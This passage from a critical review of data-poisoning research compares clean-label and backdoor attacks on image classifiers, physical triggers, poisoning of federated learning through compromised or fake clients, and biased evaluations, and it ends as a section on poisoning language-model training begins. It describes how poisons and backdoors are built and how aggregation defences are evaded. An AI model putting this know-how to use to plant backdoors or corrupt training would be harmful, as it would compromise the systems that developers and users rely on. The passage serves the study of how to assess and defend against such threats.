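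Two of the four attacks are targeted. Feature collision gives a poisoned image almost the same internal representation as the target. Convex polytope, introduced in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images, which leaves more room for error if the victim's model differs from the attacker's. The other two are backdoors whose poisoned images keep plausible labels. These images contain the trigger, a small patch, in the clean-label backdoor but not in the hidden-trigger backdoor.

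Most figures below are averages over 100 trials with random targets, so the standard error is at most about five percentage points.

| Success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Plain gradient descent, normalisation and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common modern network | 4 | 88 (already did) | 80 | 18 |
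| No pixel value changes by more than 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning data do not overlap | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4 | 16 | 86 (already did) | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which most developers do as a matter of routine. None of the reproduced baselines included it. For the two targeted attacks, an appendix separates its effect from that of the optimiser. With the Adam optimiser, adding augmentation and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values) reduced success to 42% for feature collision and 37% for convex polytope. Switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent then reduced convex polytope to 12%, but feature collision came out at 51%, a rise small enough to be chance. The paper's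 general statement that models trained with gradient descent are much harder to poison therefore holds for only one of these two attacks. (Its main text also gives 19% where the appendix has 12%.)

More realistic conditions do not always reduce attack success. Convex polytope succeeded every time when the pretraining and fine-tuning data came from different datasets. The original experiments tested only certain pairs of classes, but this did not inflate their success rates. On those pairs, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time and convex polytope 83%, slightly less than on random pairs.

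The size of the training set also affected attack success, even at a constant poisoning rate of 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the set from 500 images to 50,000, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78% and that of the clean-label backdoor from 6% to 92%, while that of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%. A percentage budget is therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

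### The attacks under common rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same rules. In the transfer setting, the victim takes a frozen feature extractor trained on other images and trains only a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker has either that same extractor (white-box) or one with a different architecture (black-box). In the from-scratch setting, 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned. They also ran tests on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 250 poisoned images.

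| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
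| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The appendix gives somewhat lower transfer figures on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks, such as 16% instead of 22% for feature collision, but the pattern is the same.

Black-box success rates of 7% to 10% are only a few percentage points above what would be expected without an attack. Models fine-tuned on the clean CIFAR-10 subset misclassify 20% to 25% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random image would get the attacker's chosen label 2% to 3% of the time.

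The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, a faster variant of convex polytope that keeps the target near the centre of the poisoned images' representations, falls from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker does not know the extractor. The higher figure clearly depends on white-box knowledge, but the attacks in this test were designed against only one architecture. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded 17% of the time against unknown architectures, and 69% when the attacker had designed the poison against several architectures at once. That budget is very generous, since an entire class has only 250 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider even 25 a lot. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the most common source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

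That small count is the only part of the study that addresses how often an assumption holds. The other experiments show how much an attack depends on a condition, but an estimate of risk also needs the share of victims who meet it. If a share q of victims use an extractor that the attacker has, and the rest use one the attacker doesn't know, the average success rate is

q × 85% + (1 − q) × 8.5%

for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. That is 16% if q is 10%, and 54% if q is 60%. No number of further trials on CIFAR-10 would determine q.

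The common rules also keep one advantage for the attacker, who alters images already in the training set rather than adding new ones. Xu and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have no control over the clean data, and that replacing part of it makes the attack easier than adding to it.

Some recent work still measures attacks mainly under conditions that favour the attacker. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested simple backdoors on MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST dataset, using logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. Success rates were very high for all three, so the weakness is not limited to deep networks.

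### Why feature collision needs a frozen extractor

Let f be the frozen extractor and f(x) its representation of an image x. The victim trains a linear classifier with the score

s(x) = w · f(x) + b,

where a positive score means the label the attacker wants. The poisoned image p looks like an ordinary member of that class, so it has that label in the training set, and training pushes its score up to some positive value m. The score of the target t is then

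s(t) = s(p) − w · (f(p) − f(t)) ≥ m − ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖.

If the poison's and target's representations are less than m/‖w‖ apart, the target's score must also be positive. Any classifier that labels the poison confidently enough will therefore give the target the same, incorrect label, even though the victim never trained on the target.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier for dogs and fish whose feature extractor was frozen. They made 1,099 attacks, each with a different target and only one poisoned image, and all succeeded. On average, the poison rotated the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees. The classifier was easy to attack because its final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues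 note that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

When the victim trains every layer, f itself changes to some new extractor f′. The inequality still holds, but it now involves the distance between f′(p) and f′(t), and the attacker only made the distance under f small. Shafahi and colleagues traced what happens in a small network trained on CIFAR-10:

1. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the target aeroplane have overlapping representations.
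2. Training penalises the network for treating the poison as an aeroplane. It can reduce this penalty by moving the boundary or by changing the earlier layers.
3. The earlier layers change. The poison looks like a frog, and the network learns to represent it as one.
4. The aeroplane's representation stays among the other aeroplanes, and the boundary hardly moves. The attack fails.

Training on the poison corrected the flaw in the extractor that the attacker had exploited. To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, so that the network could not easily separate them from it. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. The 92% in the benchmark's first row comes from this version. In that test, the victim trained all the layers, but it started from weights the attacker knew and used a low learning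 rate, so the extractor was nearly frozen.

In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues trained networks from random weights, which denied the attacker a known starting point, and poison made by feature collision had a 0% success rate at every budget. Their own attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training on many partly trained models, and adjusts the poison until those steps tend to cause the desired error. With 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. Data augmentation reduced this only moderately. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML service, which hides its architecture and training procedure from users. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of trials.

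*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) also works without a frozen extractor. Its poison is designed to change the weights during training in the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would. The attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights or the order of the data. The paper reports reliable success on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, with 0.1% of the images poisoned. In the benchmark, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against the architecture the poison was designed for, and 25% and 8% of the time against two others. Targeted poisoning in general therefore doesn't depend on a frozen extractor, although the success of feature collision does.

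The assumption of a frozen extractor can favour one attacker and hinder another. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) examined an attack that alters training images so that a model learns nothing useful from them. Networks trained from random weights were much more vulnerable than those that started from a good extractor, and freezing that extractor made the networks more robust still. Against a frozen extractor, the attack with no limit on its budget did only about as much damage as a different method with a budget of 3%.

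### Targets and triggers in front of a camera

Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image because they could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again. They describe the result as an upper bound on how well the attacks would work on a changed view of the object. That is doubtful. A mirror image differs from the original in almost every pixel but has the same lighting, distance and background, so a new photograph might be easier or harder for the attacker. The fall in feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7% does show that the attack depended on the particular image rather than on the object in it.

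An attacker who expects the view of an object to change can design poison against several photographs of it. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on photographs of the object that the attack had not used. It succeeded 49.56% of the time, which the paper describes as an improvement of over 16% on the single-image version, with no increase in the number of poisoned images. The attack did not rely on having the exact test photograph, but the feature extractor was still frozen, which favours the attacker.

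Backdoor triggers have a similar problem when they are photographed. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tests a standard backdoor whose trigger is a small square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. Moving the square two or three pixels at test time, in images 32 pixels wide, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square also weakened the attack, and flipping the whole image reduced success to about 1%.

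They then randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and attack success returned to 100% even when the victim transformed the test images. This version also worked on printed images photographed from near and far, where the standard attack failed, but they tested only a few. Their procedure applies a new random transformation each time a poisoned image is used in training, which a dishonest trainer can do but an outsider who plants fixed images cannot.

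Everyday objects worked better as triggers than these results would suggest. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven triggers such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. Six of the seven made one face-recognition model identify the wearer as the attacker's chosen person at least 98% of the time. The attack usually survived blurring, compression and noise. Earrings succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time across three models, because the models relied on features near the centre of the face.

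In the study by Wenger and colleagues, the attacker mislabelled 25% of the training images, and they reported that a highly effective attack needs 15% to 25%. The attacker also had photographs of people in the dataset wearing the trigger. In a test with a weaker attacker, who contributed data for only 10 of the 75 people and poisoned a quarter of it, sunglasses still worked every time, but the success rate with white tape fell to 68%. The study is good evidence that ordinary objects can serve as triggers, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant such a backdoor.

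Later work on object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as naming them, also suggests that the type of trigger matters. *Detector Collapse* (2024) varied the camera's angle from 15 to 165 degrees and its distance from one to five metres. Triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the view changed, so the paper used a natural object, a basketball, as the trigger instead. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma and colleagues (2022) had also used natural objects as triggers, and found their backdoor robust to movement, distance, angle and lighting across 19 videos. Their attacker either trains the model for the victim or supplies a tampered pretrained one.

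In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a spatial interaction between objects instead of a visual pattern. Success was near 100% in four videos with varied conditions and about 5% lower in two with extreme angles and distances. *BadCLIP++* (2026) used two phone cameras to compare printed triggers on models that learn to match images with text. Two older methods became much less effective when the trigger was tilted or off-centre, while the paper's own method remained effective despite rotation, partial covering and printing errors. A low physical success rate for a fixed patch is therefore weak evidence that triggers designed for the camera would also fail.

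### Easy and hard targets

Xu and colleagues measured how much the difficulty varies between targets by running Witches' Brew against 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per pair of image and class and 1% of the data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs and in less than 40% of trials for 17.44%.

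They propose measures that predict a target's difficulty without running an attack. The first is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions for an image over the whole course of clean training. With M training runs of N passes through the data,

EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N).

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes, or 4,000 predictions per image. An image whose predicted label keeps changing presumably lies close to a boundary between classes, where a little poison can push it across. A variant, the dominant prediction score, counts the most frequent prediction instead of the correct one, so it doesn't require the true label.

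EPA takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants. Two finer measures do. Let w be the weights of a clean model and g the gradient of its loss when the target carries the attacker's label. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step along −g that produces the error:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the weights w − ηg give the target the attacker's label.

The budget lower bound τ then estimates how much poison it would take to reach those altered weights, v. Training can settle at v only if the poison's pull on the weights cancels that of the clean data, and there is a ceiling on how much each poisoned item can contribute. This gives

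τ = max(0, v · h / K),

where h is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at v, and K depends only on the number of classes. A poisoning rate below τ cannot make training settle at v. That is weaker than a certificate for the target, because other weights might produce the same error with less poison.

Xu and colleagues tested EPA with 72,000 attacks on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each CIFAR-10 class. For aeroplanes, Witches' Brew succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Some low-EPA images hardly need an attack. One car has an EPA of 0.0275, which means that clean models almost never recognised it as a car. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues exclude these combinations when they compare δ and τ, but they don't describe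 excluding them from the 93.83% figure.

The transfer-learning test is better controlled because it used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively. The benchmark's averages for these attacks, 85% and 22%, don't show differences this large.

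In one test, poisoning 5% of the data instead of 1% raised attack success on ten hard targets (images with high EPA) only from 64% to 73%. On low-EPA images, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for 70% success.

The measures are less reliable away from the extremes. Across 200 random images from one class, the correlation between EPA and success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for Witches' Brew, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation in Witches' Brew's success. EPA's prediction failed on TinyImageNet, where in one comparison Witches' Brew succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class were too few for stable training. On CIFAR-10, the finer measures usually identified the easier of two wrong labels, but for three of the ten classes at least one measure indicated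 the harder label.

### Whether the attacker can choose the target

The relevant success rate depends on how much choice of target the attacker has. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a security system to classify a particular piece of luggage as safe. That attacker has one target t, so the relevant figure is s(t), the success rate for that target. A defender who doesn't know t can average s(t) over the likely targets of such attackers. An average over random test images is a reasonable substitute only if those images resemble the likely targets.

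Other attackers have many acceptable targets. Someone who wants to embarrass a company by making its classifier fail on some harmless picture can pick an easy one, so the relevant figure is the maximum of s(t) over all acceptable pictures. In the aeroplane experiment this is close to 100%, well above the average of 79%. The maximum is uncertain, though, because eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 69% at the 95% confidence level.

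Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, which they call a worst-case evaluation. These targets are the worst case for the attacker, so they are a demanding test of a claim that an attack works on any target. Success on them is a poor estimate of worst-case risk to the system, since an attacker with a choice would avoid them. Xu and colleagues also recommend that defenders give extra protection to the images that are easiest to poison.

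An attacker needs information to identify easy targets. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 aeroplanes that their model classified with the least confidence, and the attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of random targets. They had the model's weights, which are also all an attacker needs to calculate the poisoning distance. Calculating EPA requires the training data and enough computing power to train many models. Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker throughout, so their results don't show whether an outsider who has to guess the architecture could identify the easy targets, or whether those targets would still be easy to attack.

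## Simulations of federated learning at production scale

In the image experiments, researchers chose how much of the training data the attacker controlled and had little to check that choice against. Such a check is easier in federated learning, because the attacker has to control some of the devices that train the model, and the number of devices that run a popular app is roughly known.

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk. A server runs the training in rounds:

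1. The server picks n of the N clients and sends them the current model, with weights θ.
2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own data, which gives new weights θₖ, and sends back the update uₖ = θₖ − θ.
3. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule f and changes the weights to θ + η × f(u₁, …, uₙ), where η sets the size of the step.

In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other devices, and only a small fraction take part in any round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all take part in every round.

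### Aggregation rules and poisoned clients

The simplest aggregation rule is the average, and one bad update can ruin it. Suppose that nine honest clients want to raise some weight by 1, and an attacker's client sends −1,000. The average of the ten updates is −99.1. Other rules limit the damage:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight, here 1.
- The trimmed mean drops the m highest and m lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With m = 1, the result is again 1.
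- Norm-bounding shrinks any update whose overall length exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 2 and the model has only this one weight, the attacker's −1,000 becomes −2, and the average is 0.7.
- Multi-Krum discards whole updates that lie far from the others.

In experiments, researchers usually help the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum by giving the server the number of malicious clients, which the operator of a real server would have to guess.

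An attacker can poison either a client's data or its updates. Data poisoning changes only the examples stored on the device, and the client's software then computes the update as usual. In update poisoning, which most researchers call model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and sends any numbers they like. Update poisoning is more powerful because some updates cannot result from any data. For example, the function max(x, y) has a slope of 0 or 1 with respect to x, so no poisoned example can produce a slope of 1,000, but an attacker who controls the software can send that number.

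### Two practical attackers

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the usual assumptions about attackers with the systems that companies run. Earlier attack papers had assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of the clients, and defence papers up to 50%. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% means controlling 250 million Android devices. The percentage had looked less extreme in the earlier simulations because they typically had only 50 to 100 clients, all active in every round.

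Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a real attacker could poison the data of at most about 0.1% of clients and the updates of at most about 0.01%. With a billion clients, that is still a million devices with poisoned data or 100,000 with poisoned updates. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks. Two of those experts, Kairouz and Ramage, worked at Google and co-wrote the paper.

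The cost estimates behind the limits are easier to check. At about $25 each, 100,000 cheap phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into each phone's operating system, avoid Android's abuse detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A team with those skills could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of the clients, but could probably take over the server as well.

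The paper then sorts attackers by three properties. They poison data or updates, they can or cannot see the model during training, and they either act once at the start or adapt as training goes on. Of the eight combinations, Shejwalkar and colleagues reject six:

- Anyone who controls a client's software can see the model that the server sends to it. Two combinations, in which the attacker poisons updates without seeing the model, are therefore impossible.
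- Anyone who can see the model has already broken into devices and would choose adaptive update poisoning, the strongest attack available. This removes three weaker combinations.
- Anyone who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, which removes adaptive data poisoning without access to the model.

Of the two remaining attackers, one poisons data once, without seeing the model, and the other has white-box access and poisons updates throughout training. The argument against adaptive data poisoning assumes that an attacker cannot learn about the model in training by using the app. According to the paper, this holds because the phone runs one model for its user and trains a different one.

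### Losses with and without defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated both attackers on three datasets, with the aim of lowering overall accuracy. They divided FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. Their introduction gives these results for plain averaging:

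| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Data poisoning reduced accuracy only slightly, even though the experiment favoured the attacker in one respect. On CIFAR-10, each compromised client trained on 50,000 poisoned images, as many as in the whole original training set, while an honest client had about 50. When the researchers limited compromised clients to 100 times as much data as the average honest client, which they consider the practical maximum, the accuracy losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 were negligible even with 1% of clients compromised. Limiting the size of each client's dataset is therefore a simple defence, and the client's own software could enforce the limit because this attacker cannot alter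 the software.

Simple defences also worked well against poisoned updates. The attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings when the server used norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, even with 1% of clients compromised, 100 times the supposed practical maximum. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, the attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm-bounding.

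Norm-bounding has a practical advantage over Multi-Krum because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of updates, while Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number. Combining 5,000 updates instead of 50 takes about 100 times as much computation with norm-bounding and 10,000 times as much with Multi-Krum.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no effect in cross-silo learning, even with plain averaging. They did not test update poisoning in this setting. They regard it as impractical there because the participants are organisations with contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside one of them for a long time.

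### Is plain averaging robust?

The losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for poisoned updates do not support their description of production cross-device learning as "highly robust" even with plain averaging. On FEMNIST, poisoned updates from 0.01% of clients raised the model's error rate by ten percentage points, from 16.6% to 26.6%. That loss is larger than a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%, which they argue would be significant for a production system because a competitor could benefit from it.

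The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the accuracy loss. For FEMNIST, its results section gives a loss of about two points from poisoned updates and about five from poisoned data, whereas its introduction gives ten and two respectively. Even the lower pair of figures includes a five-point loss, which is significant by the paper's own standard.

The measure of damage may understate the problem further. The researchers recorded the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, not its accuracy at the end. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, once the server picks a single compromised client, the attacker can send an update so large that the model learns nothing more. A model that trains normally for 300 rounds and then collapses would still get a good score. This measure is fair if a company tests every version and keeps the best one, but not if it releases the last.

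Plain averaging did reasonably well in the simulations mainly because the server seldom picked a compromised client. If a share M of clients is compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ.

With M = 0.01% and n = 50, as on FEMNIST, the chance that a round includes a compromised client is 0.5%, so the attacker waits 200 rounds on average. But production servers may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, according to the same paper. The chance is then 39% and the average wait is less than three rounds, so the model would collapse before it had learned much. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more clients strengthened this attack under plain averaging but made no noticeable difference under the other rules. Their simulations had a realistic share of compromised clients but unrealistically few clients per round, which favoured the defender.

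In a related objection, *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) argues that security depends on the worst case, and that one compromised client can do great damage if the server picks it near the end of training, when the model has no time to recover. At the 0.01% rate, the chance that the server picks at least one compromised client in the last ten rounds is about 5% with 50 clients per round and over 99% with 5,000.

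The server can stop an attack this crude simply by limiting the size of the updates. The results therefore support the paper's claim about simple defences much better than its claim about plain averaging. Real systems may not have such defences, however. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 software platforms for federated learning, 11 of which come with no specific protection against poisoning.

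All these results concern indiscriminate poisoning. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues note in their appendix that simple label-flipping had planted backdoors despite modern defences but failed to lower overall accuracy. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) tested two existing backdoor attacks with 5,600 clients and found only modest differences between compromising 0.1% and 1% of them. Controlling only a small share of clients may therefore hinder backdoor attacks less than it hinders indiscriminate ones.

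### Fake clients

The 0.01% limit depends on the cost of breaking into real phones. Cao and Gong instead consider an attacker who creates fake clients. Free software can emulate several Android phones on one computer, and the attacker fully controls each one. The fake clients have no genuine data, and the attacker knows nothing about the system except the models the server sends out.

The attack uses fake clients to pull the model towards another one that performs no better than chance. The fake clients push in a consistent direction each round, so their effects add up. In simulations with 1,000 genuine clients, adding 1% fake clients reduced the model to random guessing when the server used plain averaging. When the server used the trimmed mean, adding 10% lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and adding 25% lowered it by 49%. Two simpler attacks with 10% fake clients lowered it by at most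 4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy under attack was at most 68% when the server combined the trimmed mean with a limit on the size of updates, compared with 85% without an attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded the fake-client attacker by assuming that production systems can keep fake accounts out. They say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. The disagreement is therefore about how well companies verify their clients, which neither simulation measures. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) calls the fake-client attacker the most realistic one and gives Google's next-word prediction as a possible target.

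Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, try to reconcile the two positions. They say that an attacker cannot inject large numbers of fake clients into well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri, but could do so in apps built on less secure platforms. They cite the 2021 paper for the claim about Gboard and Siri, but that paper assumed such protection without testing it.

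They also studied a hybrid attacker, who breaks into a few real clients and uses their data to generate synthetic data for many fake ones. To compare costs, they assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and only one in 100 has the target app, so a compromised client with real data costs $100. The table shows attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 clients when the attacker controls 20% of the total and the server uses the median.

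| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78 |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29 |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.71 |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49 |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61 |

In a similar set-up used by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model trained with the median reached 84.2% accuracy without an attack, and random guessing gives 10%. Breaking into one real client thus made the attack almost as damaging as breaking into 200, at about 1% of the cost. That client had no images from three of the ten classes.

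These prices apply to a system with 1,000 clients. In a system with a billion genuine clients, an attacker would need 250 million fake ones to make up 20% of the total, which would cost $250 million at $1 each. Emulated phones may be cheaper, but the server would still have to accept them all. The same percentage may be realistic for a new app with a few thousand users, even though it is absurd for Gboard.

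### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

Chen and colleagues describe three mismatches between research and practice, and their main experiments concern backdoors.

Many experimenters guarantee the attacker a place in every training round, although real servers pick clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker has to control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of those picked are malicious. Some attacks also require seeing honest clients' updates before sending malicious ones, including several of the 15 attacks in a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement impractical, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline.

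Another of their examples exaggerates the difficulty of an attack. They calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance of happening when the server picks 10% of clients in each round. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be picked in each round. The chance of that is about 67% per round, or 13% for five given rounds in a row, so such runs would be common over hundreds of rounds.

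The second mismatch is that researchers often use simple image datasets and give every client the same mix of data, the same computing power and a reliable connection, whereas real clients differ in all three. The third is reporting only the success rate in the last round, which does not show whether the backdoor is stable or has damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

To test the effect of these choices, Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a software framework that runs attacks on image, text and tabular data. They simulated 100 clients, 10 per round, with plain averaging and no defences. They reported the average success rate over the final 10% of rounds, rather than the last round's rate, and how much it varied.

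Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to the maximum success rate on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the EdgeCase attack still worked consistently, but three others had much lower success rates at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase, the DBA attack reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there too, which would make the attack hard to hide. Several attacks remained highly successful on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Adding malicious clients sometimes made an attack less successful.

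The study shows that success rates from ideal simulations often don't carry over to practical settings, but it gives no general correction for them. Chen and colleagues graph the drops without stating an average. Their ideal and practical settings differ only in how varied the clients' data, devices and connections are, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of guaranteed participation or a large malicious share. The practical setting still favours the attacker in other ways. Between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious, which is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for poisoned updates, and the server has no defence.

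Studies in this area still commonly assume that a large share of clients is malicious. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients and picks only 1% of them per round, but it varies the malicious share from 1% to 30%. Against the SignGuard defence, the measured impact of its attack rose from 22.47 with 5% malicious clients to 73.22 with 20%.

### Tests that favour the defender

Researchers who propose a defence have the opposite incentive, since a weak attack makes their method look better. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. According to its abstract, about 30% tested only on MNIST, although the main text is less clear about whether they also used other datasets. About 40% used simplistic attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, that earlier work had found to be weak. About half gave all clients the same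 mix of data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the dataset matters by attacking the trimmed mean defence with 20% malicious clients. The attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have overstated the defence's robustness, because the task is easy.

The choice of attack matters as much. The defence FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far from the prediction. With the usual averaging algorithm, it missed every malicious client on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, and at least two thirds of them on CIFAR-10, when Khan and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack they had designed. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers typically test each defence in isolation and against only a few attacks.

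Some of the practices found in the survey favour the attacker instead. About 40% of the papers used a slow training algorithm, which gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. On MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of the slow algorithm, but only from 98% to 96% with a faster one that needed 50 rounds. Only 24% of the papers simulated cross-device learning, where an attacker would find it hardest to control a large share of the clients. A single experiment can therefore give the attacker generous access but test only a weak attack. The tests by Khan and colleagues are also biased towards the attacker, since most of them assume control of 20% of the clients and full knowledge of the honest clients' updates.

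Their largest simulation used posts from about 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 50 clients per round. The attack did serious damage with 20% malicious clients, or about 60,000 users. With a small malicious share, it had no effect even on plain averaging. (The paper puts the threshold at 5% in one sentence and at 2% in another.)

Khan and colleagues present this as evidence that scale protects federated learning, but the result probably depends on the attack they chose. With 1% malicious clients and 50 clients per round, about 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious client, or nearly 600 of the simulation's 1,500 rounds. That would have given an attacker ample opportunity to ruin the model by sending the enormous updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues used against plain averaging. The simulated attack came from a family designed to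 get past rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum, which reject extreme values, but an attack on plain averaging doesn't need to avoid extreme values. The server also used a version of Adam, whose rescaling may have reduced the damage.

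## Training experiments on language models

An outsider's chance of poisoning a language model depends on the stage of training, because developers get the data for each stage from different sources.

### The stages and who can reach them

In pretraining, the model learns from web text by predicting the next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to follow instructions, using examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better.

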